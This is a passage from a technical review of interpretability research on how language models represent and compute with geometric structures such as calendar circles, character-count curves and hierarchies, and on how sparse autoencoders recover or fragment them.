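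In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually did better than swapping all five components and leaving the rest alone. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

Swapping days in the plane that the researchers had found by clustering autoencoder latents also favored the new answer. At layer 8 of Mistral, the swap left that answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) 2.01 above the old answer's on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to these prompts. When the researchers used both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, but the fitted plane had no effect. This is good evidence that the model relies on the autoencoder's plane, since nobody had fitted it to arithmetic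 prompts.

Engels and colleagues also tried positions off the circle, from the centre out to twice the radius. In Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day. However, they recorded only the top answer at each position. We would see the same seven wedges if later layers identified the nearest day and then added by a method that doesn't use a circle.

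### Addition in base ten

Engels and colleagues left open how the model adds. As the example of six months after August showed, Llama-3.1-8B first computes an ordinary sum, then converts it to a month. To locate the addition, Feucht and colleagues trained a method to find a subspace where patching in values from another prompt produces the predicted answer. At the last token, just before layer 18's MLP, they could swap either the starting month or the number of months to add, with success rates above 90%. Just after this MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but they could now swap the answer. Layer 18's MLP therefore does much of the adding.

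If the model computed its answer by rotating around the ring of months, that ring should be present during the computation. Feucht and colleagues found the ring at the month's own token in every layer, but at the last token they could not reliably find a ring of answers until layers 22 to 25.

The model's mistakes are also evidence against rotation. Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when it was higher and the answer wrapped round into another year. For weekdays, accuracy fell from 95% to 65%. When the model got a question like "twenty months after October" wrong, patching its intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt still produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. Converting the sum to a month is evidently the harder step. Patching in the other direction, from a prompt such as "6+8=" into a month question, made the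 model answer February. Patches of this kind succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

Layer 18 contains circles, but their periods don't match those of a calendar. Linear probes trained on ordinary addition recovered the sine and cosine of $2\pi n/T$, where $n$ is the sum, for $T$ = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Numbers that differ by $T$ share a position on the circle of period $T$. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum, 22, is at position 2 on the circles of period 5, 10 and 20, and at the even position on the circle of period 2. The short periods separate neighbouring numbers, and the long ones separate 22 from 2 and 42. Switching off the two neurons that write to the period-2 circle moved probability from the correct month to the months next to it.

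Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already described a similar structure for plain sums. They model a number as a point on a *helix*, with one coordinate that grows steadily as the number increases and others that trace circles. In their account, the model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices, the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs and a few attention heads convert that into the answer. At some layers, a 9-parameter helix for $a+b$ fitted the last token's activations better than a 27-dimensional PCA.

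Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that three language models use the clock method, because that method's central step is to build the helix for the answer. That inference seems a little hasty, since a model could compute the sum in some other way and still represent the result as a point on a helix.

Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, that write to the subspace holding the sum. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group fires with one of the periods and writes to the circle with the same period. Llama's neurons also multiply two readings of the activation. On calendar questions, in about 17 of the 28, one reading responds to the starting value and the other to the number of steps. The clock formulas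 require products of this kind, though nobody has shown that the neurons compute those formulas exactly. On ordinary sums, the separation is less clear because both readings respond to both numbers.

To test whether the model uses the base-ten circles for months, the researchers used probes trained on ordinary addition to change the model's representation of the sum in month prompts. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and such changes generally worked. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, which suggests that the model also represents the sum in some other way.

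The two studies' measurements are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day at its own token, in early layers, while Feucht and colleagues studied the addition at the last token, in the middle of the network. Llama seems to receive the month as a position on a ring of twelve, add on circles that suit decimal numbers, and put the answer back on a ring of twelve a few layers later. The claim by Engels and colleagues that the calendar circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks therefore no longer holds for Llama. Mistral may be different, since Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and don't assume that others work the same way. They also tested only forward steps, not questions such as how many months lie between July and September.

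The evidence for weekdays is weaker than for months, because it isn't clear which number represents each day in Llama. Sums patched from weekday questions were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues call this messy and do not claim to understand it. Even so, the addition neurons matter for weekdays too.

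### Counting characters along a curve

Predicting line breaks is a clearer case of computing with a shape. Much of the text that language models learn from, such as old emails and court rulings, has lines of fixed width. To predict the next token in such text, a model must determine whether the next word still fits on the line. Its input consists only of tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths.

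*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, lines can hold 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters, counting the space before it, so the model should predict a newline. If the next word were "tin", it would fit, because the line would reach only 46.

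Several *attention heads*, the units that move information between tokens, together count the characters since the last newline. Each head attends to the newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent ones, so the share left on the newline gives a rough count of tokens. The head converts this to characters at about four per token and corrects for recent tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Each first-layer head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the heads shift their attention at different points, so the sum of their outputs is a curve. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

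By then, the average activations for the counts from 1 to 150 lie in order along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but this does not show that the model stores the count as length along one direction. Storing it that way would require an enormous vector for 150 to keep 41 and 42 distinguishable. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart with vectors of roughly constant length. The representation is still imprecise, and probes for the count are typically off by about five characters.

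**Comparing.** Each newline token carries the width of the line that it ends, on a similar curve. The model now has to subtract the current count from that width. An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and the earlier token's by another, and attends strongly where the dot product of the results is large. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call *boundary heads*, use these matrices to twist one curve against the other. On a plain circle, with the count $i$ at angle $\omega i$ and the width $k$ at angle $\omega k$, turning the counts forward by $\omega r$ would give the dot product

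$$\cos\big(\omega(k-i-r)\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $r$ characters remain, whatever the width of the line. With a single dimension, the head could only multiply $i$ by $k$, and the product has no peak near the end of the line.

The real curves are more complicated than circles, but the researchers checked the twist directly by passing their count and width probes through the head's matrices. Before the twist, the best-matching pairs of probes were for equal counts and widths, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25. Afterwards, the best matches paired each count with a slightly larger width, with a similarity near 1. A single head can respond equally to 5 and to 17 remaining characters, so the model uses about three at a time, each with a different offset. Their outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions along which the numbers of characters left are evenly spaced.

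Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Each combination of the two therefore has its own point when their vectors are added, and a flat boundary separates the combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, that boundary predicted newlines with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers think this explains only part of the final step, because it doesn't cover how the model handles words of several tokens.

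Interventions support this account. Removing the count's subspace in an early layer hurt predictions mainly where the next token was a newline. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, within the six dimensions only, changed whether the model broke the line. Like the weekday swaps, these replacements show that the model uses positions on the curve, but they don't by themselves show that it needs the curve's shape. The evidence for the shape comes from the weights, because the twist works only if the two curves match when one is shifted against the other.

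The mechanism also predicts that the model will make mistakes if its counting heads attend to the wrong place. Some of these heads attend to the string "@@" in listings of code changes, where it marks a new place to start counting. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted a newline. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most lowered the probability of a newline moderately. The few that lowered it much more were mostly code symbols and delimiters.

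Gurnee and colleagues regard the curve as equivalent to a description using ten dictionary latents, each active over its own range of counts. The latents led them to the curve, but describing the activations through the latents and their interactions takes much longer. How the model combines the widths of several earlier lines remains unstudied.

### Steering along the curve

If the shape matters, steering should work better when it follows the shape. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters ("What letter comes four letters after M?") and ages. They averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer, and joined the averages with a smooth curve. They did the same for the outputs. An output here is a list of probabilities,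 one for each possible answer and one for everything else, and the distance between two such lists $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\|\sqrt p-\sqrt q\,\big\|.$$

The outputs for the seven weekdays also form a ring, because most of the probability not assigned to the correct day goes to the days just before and after it.

They first checked whether path lengths along the activation curve match path lengths along the output curve. In the forward half of the two-way test, they then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps along the activation curve and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. In the reverse half, they chose a path along the output curve, searched for activations that would produce it, and measured how closely those activations followed the activation curve. The table compares each result with the result for a straight line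 between the same two activations.

| Task | Correlation with output path length (curve / straight) | Departure from output curve (curve / straight) | $R^2$ with activation curve (reverse search / straight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

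Steering along the curve moved probability through the values in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Steering along a straight line made probability jump between values that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any of the possible answers.

A small calculation shows where the jumps come from. Suppose each day's score is the dot product of the activation with that day's unit vector, and we steer in a straight line from Monday to Thursday. Let $c_k$ be the cosine between two days that are $k$ days apart. At the midpoint, Monday and Thursday each score $(1+c_3)/2$, and Tuesday and Wednesday each score $(c_1+c_2)/2$. If the days formed a flat, regular heptagon, these scores would be 0.05 and 0.20, so Tuesday and Wednesday would score highest and there would be no jump. If the seven vectors were all perpendicular, the scores would be 0.5 and 0, and probability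 would move directly from Monday to Thursday. The jumps therefore suggest that the day vectors span more than two dimensions. They don't show that the days lie on a continuous curve, since seven unrelated directions would also produce them.

The fitting method also guarantees part of the forward result, because the fitted curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. The reverse test could more easily have failed, because many different activations could produce the same output. The search still ended much closer to the activation curve than a straight line would be, except for ages, where the match was only moderate.

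Wurgaft and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a small video model that predicts the next frame as a car drives in and out of a valley. Unlike the day of the week, position in the valley is truly continuous. Path lengths on the two curves correlated at 0.99, against 0.06 for straight lines. However, the researchers computed the "output" probabilities from distances between the same activations, so a close match was likely. The decoded images are better evidence. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill, while along the straight line it blurred and then jumped to its destination.

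The language results are limited evidence about computation because the steering was done at layer 28, near the output of a 32-layer network. On calendar questions, Llama has computed the sum by layer 18 and placed the answer on a ring by about layer 25, so steering at layer 28 changes an answer the model has already computed. At layer 2, by contrast, equal steps around the weekday ring changed the output in jumps. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they directly changed only the model's outputs, and they leave intermediate quantities for later work. The sum at layer 18 would be a natural one to try because it lies on several circles at once, and a straight line from 14 to 15 cuts across all of them.

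## Where do the shapes come from?

A language model learns from text alone, so a ring of months could reflect how writers use the month names. Training could also have produced the ring because later layers use it. The first explanation is easiest to study in word2vec, which has one fixed vector per word and no later layers. Nava and Wyart derived the geometry of trees from $M_{ij}$, the measure of co-occurrence relative to chance that word2vec's dot products approximate. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure to derive the geometry of time and place.

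### Words on a calendar

Give each word a position $x_i$ on a line, a circle or a map. Karkada and colleagues assume that

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,C\big(\mathrm{dist}(x_i,x_j)\big),$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability of finding $i$ and $j$ close together. Relative to chance, January then meets March exactly as often as June meets August. They call this *translation symmetry*, because moving both words by the same amount changes nothing. $M_{ij}$ then depends only on distance too. They also assume that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues and that the vectors have enough dimensions for their dot products to equal $M$ exactly. Their theorem states that if the words are evenly spaced round a circle, every principal component of their vectors is a sine or cosine of position.

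A made-up example with seven days shows why. Let $M$ be 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbouring days, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.2 for days three apart. Monday's row is then

$$1,\ 0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.3,\ 0.6,$$

and every other row is the one above it shifted by one place, which makes the matrix *circulant*. Now multiply the matrix by a wave that has the value $\cos(2\pi kj/7)$ on day $j$. The days on either side of $j$ contribute in pairs, and since $\cos(a+b)+\cos(a-b)=2\cos a\cos b$, the result is the same wave multiplied by

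$$\lambda_k=1+2\big(0.6\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}+0.3\cos\tfrac{4\pi k}{7}+0.2\cos\tfrac{6\pi k}{7}\big).$$

The wave and its matching sine are therefore both eigenvectors. Together they place day $j$ at the angle $2\pi kj/7$ on a circle of radius $\sqrt{2\lambda_k/7}$. Subtracting the average vector removes the constant wave, $k=0$, and leaves three cosine-sine pairs.

| Turns per week ($k$) | Eigenvalue | Radius | Share of variance |
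|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 11% |

The leading pair of components puts the days of the week on a circle in calendar order. The other two pairs bend that circle out of its plane, so a plot of the first three components looks like a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found this saddle for the months and named it "Calendar Pringles".

Symmetry guarantees a circle, but not that the days follow calendar order around it. If the similarity is 0.6 for days two apart, 0.3 for days three apart and 0.2 for neighbours, the matrix is still circulant and its leading pair of eigenvectors still forms a circle, but the order is Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday. Calendar order depends on similarity falling as days get further apart. Real weekdays may not satisfy the symmetry very well, because Saturday probably appears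 with Sunday more often than with Friday.

### Years do not wrap round

On an open interval such as the years from 1700 to 2020, the first and last values have neighbours on only one side, so the matrix is no longer circulant. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for a similarity that decays with distance $d$ as $e^{-d/\sigma}$. The components are still waves, but they no longer come in pairs with the same frequency. If $\sigma$ is half the length of the interval, the first component completes about 0.65 of a wave and the second about 1.05, whereas on a circle both would complete exactly one. Plotting the two against each other gives an open horseshoe instead of a loop. Later components have higher frequencies and smaller amplitudes, and appear as ripples along the curve.

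These waves can also explain why linear probes recover years so well. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for a one-dimensional concept, the squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components, or faster.

The exponential poses a problem for the isometry hypothesis of Modell and colleagues, which requires one minus the cosine to grow with the *square* of a small distance, because $1-e^{-d/\sigma}$ grows with the distance itself. Keeping only the first few waves, which are smooth, restores the quadratic growth. This may partly explain why they usually had to reduce their vectors to a few dimensions before a simple metric fitted.

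### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most common words. For months and years, the statistic depended mainly on the interval between them, and an exponential fitted it well except when a word was paired with itself. They estimated $\sigma$ from these counts, derived the curves, and compared them with the word vectors. The shapes matched closely, as did the relative sizes of the components. The absolute sizes usually didn't, which they attribute to the many negative eigenvalues of the real $M$. For US states, which don't lie on a regular grid, they computed the components numerically from the distances between states. As predicted, the leading components varied slowly across the map.

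The word "May" falls off the circle of months because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when computing the components for word vectors. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which a great many Wikipedia articles cover.

Activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B have similar shapes. When the prompt was just "May", the month stayed out of place in every layer, but after "The month of the year is" the distortion faded from layer to layer. Pairwise counts can't explain that correction, since it depends on context. The match with Gemma also doesn't identify the cause, because any similarity that depends only on the interval produces the same waves. To show that counts are responsible, someone would have to train a language model on text with altered counts.

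The symmetry does not always hold in language models either. It implies that the years 1910 and 1990 take up equal lengths of the curve, but Modell and colleagues found that GPT-2's curve is stretched only towards the recent end. Keeping only a few components would not explain this, because any distortion it causes is equal at both ends.

### Removing the evidence

Karkada and colleagues altered the co-occurrence counts used for word vectors, setting the count for every pair of months to the level expected by chance, as if the text contained no information about which months go together. With vectors of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

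Other words carry the missing information. "Ski" tends to appear with December and "beach" with August, so the time of year affects a large part of the vocabulary. In a simple model with $N$ words, each associated with a particular season, the leading eigenvalues of $M$ grow in proportion to $N$, and changing the $12\times12$ entries for the months hardly affects them. Adding ten seasonal words to a vocabulary of only the months restored the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

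In the idealised theory, vectors with unlimited dimensions would reproduce the altered entries exactly and make the months perpendicular. Vectors with fewer dimensions keep only the strongest patterns in the vocabulary, including the seasons.

### When interference helps

Compression also produces circles in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), but through a different mechanism. The paper shows that interference between features can help if the features tend to occur together. The usual account of superposition treats the overlap between feature vectors as a source of noise, and Chris Olah wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* that interference always seemed harmful.

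They represented passages of Wikipedia as lists of zeros and ones that record which of 10,000 common words are present. A small network then compressed each list to $m$ numbers and tried to restore it. If $w_i$ is the vector for word $i$ and $f_i$ is 1 when the word is present, the restored value is

$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2f_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big).$$

Interference is the sum of the other words' contributions to a word's restored value. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar vectors, the presence of "December" raises the restored value for "Christmas", which is usually correct. When a passage contains all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel. Restoring "Beatles" depends even more on related words. The network could hardly restore it when it was the only input, but did much better on real passages, where related words improved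 the result 81% of the time.

With $m=1000$, the months lay on a circle. A linear decoder could recover the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, even though no two month vectors were perpendicular.

In an experiment with twelve artificial features whose correlations run in a cycle, a network with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative interference. With twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours arrangements that exploit correlations because they need less total squared length. Giving $d$ features separate vectors of length one takes a total of about $d$, while projecting them onto $m$ dimensions takes only $m$.

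The circle therefore disappears when this network has enough dimensions, whereas in Karkada and colleagues' theory, extra dimensions preserve it if the months' own counts are left intact. This network is trained to reproduce its input, which it does best by keeping the words apart, while word2vec is trained to reproduce the similarities between words. A language model predicts words from the words around them, which seems closer to word2vec, but neither group shows which case better describes a large model.

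### Curves that later layers can read

Modell and colleagues suggest that the extra bends arise because they let later layers compute more functions of the value as weighted sums. For a value $z$ between 0 and 1, an arc is enough if later layers need only $z$ itself. To make every polynomial up to degree $p$ available as a weighted sum, the network can put $1, z, z^2,\dots,z^p$ on perpendicular axes and use one more axis to keep the vector's length at one. The curve then occupies $p+2$ dimensions. With $p=2$, for example, a weighted sum can equal $4z(1-z)$, which peaks in the middle of the range, whereas along a straight line a weighted sum can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant.

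The same applies to the seven days of the week. On a flat ring, a threshold on one weighted sum can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because those two groups alternate round most of the ring. With all three pairs of waves and a constant, a weighted sum can produce any list of seven values, so a threshold can separate any group of days from the rest.

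Olah and Josh Batson had studied a forerunner of this idea in the May 2023 update. They placed many features round a circle. An input has an angle $\theta$ and a magnitude $m$, and the feature at angle $\phi$ responds with

$$x_\phi=m\cos\!\Big(\frac{\phi-\theta}{\ell}\Big)\quad\text{if } |\phi-\theta|\le\frac{\pi\ell}{2},$$

and with zero otherwise. The length scale $\ell$ sets how finely the network must distinguish angles. With $\ell=1$, a flat circle is enough, because $x_\phi$ is just the ReLU of a weighted sum of $m\cos\theta$ and $m\sin\theta$. With $\ell=\tfrac12$, each feature responds to only a quarter of the circle, while the ReLU of such a sum covers half. A fixed threshold could narrow the response at one magnitude but not at all of them, so the network needs more dimensions to get the features exactly right.

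Olah and Batson also saw what they call "emergent discretization", in which a network represents a continuous circle with separate units. They describe the results as extremely preliminary and suspect that the effect at the smallest length scale is a failure of training.

### Can we tell the explanations apart?

Both explanations predict extra bends, so the bends don't distinguish between them. Gurnee and colleagues make a functional argument that a model needs nearby counts to have similar vectors and distant counts to be easy to distinguish. They start with 150 vectors round a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and keep the five leading eigenvectors of the similarity matrix, which gives a rippled curve. This is the same calculation as for the seven days, except that the similarities come from what the task requires instead of from word counts.

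The explanations differ more clearly in where they predict shapes will appear. If a shape comes from co-occurrence, it should appear even in models that don't use it, and its irregularities should match those in the text. The circles in word2vec, the kinks at the world wars, and the ring of weekdays in GPT-2, which can't do weekday arithmetic, all fit this prediction. If a shape comes from function, it can appear even when the inputs are uncorrelated, and it should include whatever dimensions the task needs.

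Prieto and colleagues tested this with two tasks in which every pair of inputs occurs only once, so that no inputs are correlated. The tasks were modular addition and finding the direction from one US city to another. The networks still learned a circle for addition and a map for the cities. When the researchers kept only the directions that encode sines and cosines or city coordinates, accuracy fell from 100% to 94% on addition and from 98% to 93% on the map. When they removed those directions instead, accuracy fell to 3% on addition and 22% on the map. Prieto and colleagues call such features *value-coding*, as opposed to *presence-coding* features, which only detect whether something is there.

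One way to investigate where a shape comes from is to compare it with the correlations in the input. If the two don't match, as in these tasks, the shape must come from somewhere else. A match is less informative. Months are correlated in text, but their order is also useful for answering questions about dates, so both the correlations and the task could contribute to the shape. In a language model, these causes are hard to separate even in principle, because the model's task is to predict text. Representing the season, for example, helps it predict "ski" or "beach".

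A shape's origin also doesn't determine whether later layers use it. Word2vec embeddings can contain a circle that no later layer uses. In a deep network, though, training adapts later layers to the output of earlier ones, so a circle that first arose from word counts can become part of a computation. Karkada and colleagues expect models to exploit the geometry, and *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* treats its causal role as a separate question from its origin. Testing for a causal role requires interventions, like those on the months in Llama.

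## Can sparse autoencoders recover trees and curves?

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and has no term for trees or curves. An accurate reconstruction must reproduce the shape of the activations, so the dictionary has to capture that shape somehow, but the latents may divide it in a way nobody would recognise.

### Why a child latent absorbs its parent

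The word "short" starts with S, so a network that represents both the word and its first letter never represents "short" without "starts with S". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls two features a hierarchy when one, the child, occurs only with the other, the parent. Suppose the parent "starts with S" has direction $p$, the child "short" has a perpendicular direction $c$, and both have strength 1. The activation is then $p$ for "sand" and $p+c$ for "short".

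The obvious dictionary has one latent along $p$ and one along $c$. Both fire on "short", for a sparsity penalty of $1+1=2$. If the second latent instead points halfway between $p$ and $c$, it can reconstruct "short" by itself with a strength of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, provided the first latent does not fire. Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. The first latent then seems to mean "starts with S" but does not fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*, and prove that the penalty falls steadily as the child's latent takes over more of the parent.

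Absorption can occur without spare latents, unlike the fusion of *blue* and *square*. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on artificial data with four features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent). A weaker form appeared even when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

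In Park and colleagues' account of hierarchies, the vector for *mammal* is the vector for *animal* plus a perpendicular step. A *mammal* latent that has absorbed *animal* points along the whole *mammal* vector, whereas without absorption it would point along only the step. The absorbing latent therefore gives a reasonable direction for *mammal*, but the *animal* latent now fails to fire on some inputs where its concept is present.

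Chanin and colleagues found a real case in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma-2 models. One latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect vanished when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent, so the model does use the absorbed part.

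They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if none of the parent's latents activate and one other latent clearly dominates. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the spelling information has moved to another token.

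### Dictionaries with a built-in order

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation without the rest. For a list $\mathcal M$ of dictionary sizes, the reconstruction loss is

$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\Big\|h-b-\sum_{i\le m}z_i d_i\Big\|^2.$$

Suppose the smallest dictionary holds only the latent for "starts with S". If this latent fires on "short", the child feature is left unexplained and the squared error is 1. If absorption stops the latent from firing, the error is 2. When the sparsity penalty also applies to each nested dictionary, full absorption gives a lower loss than no absorption only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.63, whereas in an ordinary autoencoder it does so at any $\lambda$. A small amount of absorption can still lower the loss.

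For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues nested five dictionaries, ranging from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. They compared them with BatchTopK, a similar autoencoder that has no nesting and keeps a fixed average number of latents active. With an average of 40 active latents, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on first letters, against 0.49 for BatchTopK, and used an average of one latent per first letter instead of three. But it explained 70% of the variance in activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

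This greatly reduces absorption with a modest tradeoff, but the dictionary still isn't a tree. It sorts latents into five groups by generality, and nothing in the loss connects a latent in a later group to a particular latent in an earlier one. First letters are also an unusual hierarchy, with 26 parents and only one level below them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

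In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) change the encoder instead of the loss. An ordinary encoder computes all the latents at once, while theirs uses *matching pursuit*, an older algorithm that picks the direction with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that component, and repeats the search on what is left.

Suppose *animal* has the direction $(1,0,0)$, and the steps from *animal* to *dog* and to *cat* have the directions $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0.6,0.8)$. An activation with 1.2 of *animal* and 1 of *dog* is $(1.2,1,0)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 1.2, 1 and 0.6, so an encoder that used them directly would wrongly give *cat* a value of 0.6. Matching pursuit picks *animal* first and subtracts its part, which leaves $(0,1,0)$. It then picks *dog* and subtracts that part, which leaves zero.

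The method suits dictionaries that are *conditionally orthogonal*, meaning that directions from different levels of the hierarchy are perpendicular, while directions from the same level need not be. Costa and colleagues present this condition as a paraphrase of Park and colleagues' result, but it is stronger, because Park and colleagues proved orthogonality only for steps along one path from root to leaf.

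On synthetic trees with varying similarity between siblings, only the matching-pursuit autoencoder preserved both the overlaps within levels and the separation between levels. Autoencoders trained with hierarchical objectives were among the alternatives that did not. The researchers also report that the matching-pursuit autoencoder finds structure shared by images and text in CLIP. Each extra step can only improve the reconstruction, so a user can change the number of active latents without retraining. However, every step searches the whole dictionary again, so 40 active latents take 40 searches.

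Greedy selection alone doesn't prevent absorption. If the dictionary also contained a direction halfway between *animal* and *dog*, its dot product with the activation above would be 1.56, so matching pursuit would pick it first. Costa and colleagues prove that what remains after each step is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, but this holds for any dictionary, so it doesn't rule out absorption. Whether parents keep their own latents depends on which directions training puts in the dictionary.

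### Capturing a curve or tiling it

Each separate node in a tree could have its own latent, but a continuous curve has infinitely many points, so multiple latents have to represent it together. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways they can do this.

Let $k$ be the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve or surface. For a circle $k=2$, although one number is enough to specify a position on it. An autoencoder *captures* a manifold $\mathcal M$ if there is one fixed group $S$ of at most $k$ latents such that

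$$\Big\|x-\sum_{i\in S}z_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } x\in\mathcal M.$$

A group of latents can act as axes, with strengths that vary smoothly as the activation moves along the curve. Alternatively, the latents can *tile* the manifold, with each responding to a limited region. Tiling has two forms, *shattering* and *dilution*.

| Regime | Number of latents | What fires at one point | How pairs of latents behave |
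|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | about $k$ | the whole group | fire together |
| Shattering | many more than $k$ | one latent or very few | almost never fire together |
| Dilution | many more than $k$ | several redundant latents | some fire together, others exclude each other |

Tiling also occurs in the brain, where each place cell fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. Tiling preserves the geometry, but a single latent shows only a patch of it. Turning up that latent pushes the activation off the curve rather than along it, which Bhalla and colleagues give as a reason why steering with single latents is often unreliable.

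They also give a condition for capture. Suppose $k$ of the dictionary's directions span exactly the manifold's flat space, and no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine larger than $\mu$, positive or negative, where

$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

If the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the manifold is at most a small $\lambda$, an idealised decoder captures the manifold with an error proportional to $\lambda$. This result requires the cosines between latents' directions to stay below 1/3 for a circle and below 1/11 for a manifold in six dimensions. The theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains suitable axes, so it doesn't show when training would find them. A dictionary that tiles a circle finely fails the cosine condition because neighbouring latents have similar directions.

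Unlike a real encoder with ReLU, the idealised decoder can also use negative strengths. With ReLU, two latents can only produce points in the wedge between their directions, so they can explain at most three quarters of the variance of a circle centred on the origin. Covering the whole circle takes at least three latents, and three evenly spaced directions have pairwise cosines of −0.5, which already breaks the theorem's condition. A bias could move the origin outside the circle, but the autoencoder has only one bias for all its manifolds. Failing to reconstruct such a circle with exactly $k$ latents is therefore weak evidence of fragmentation, while needing many times $k$ is better evidence.

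### Tests on artificial manifolds and on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data built from known manifolds: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. They made six variants of each type, placed the 48 manifolds at random orientations in 128 dimensions, and formed each input by adding one point from each of four manifolds. They then trained autoencoders with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. To score how well an autoencoder captured a manifold, they picked the $k$ latents whose directions best explained it and measured how well these latents alone reconstructed it.

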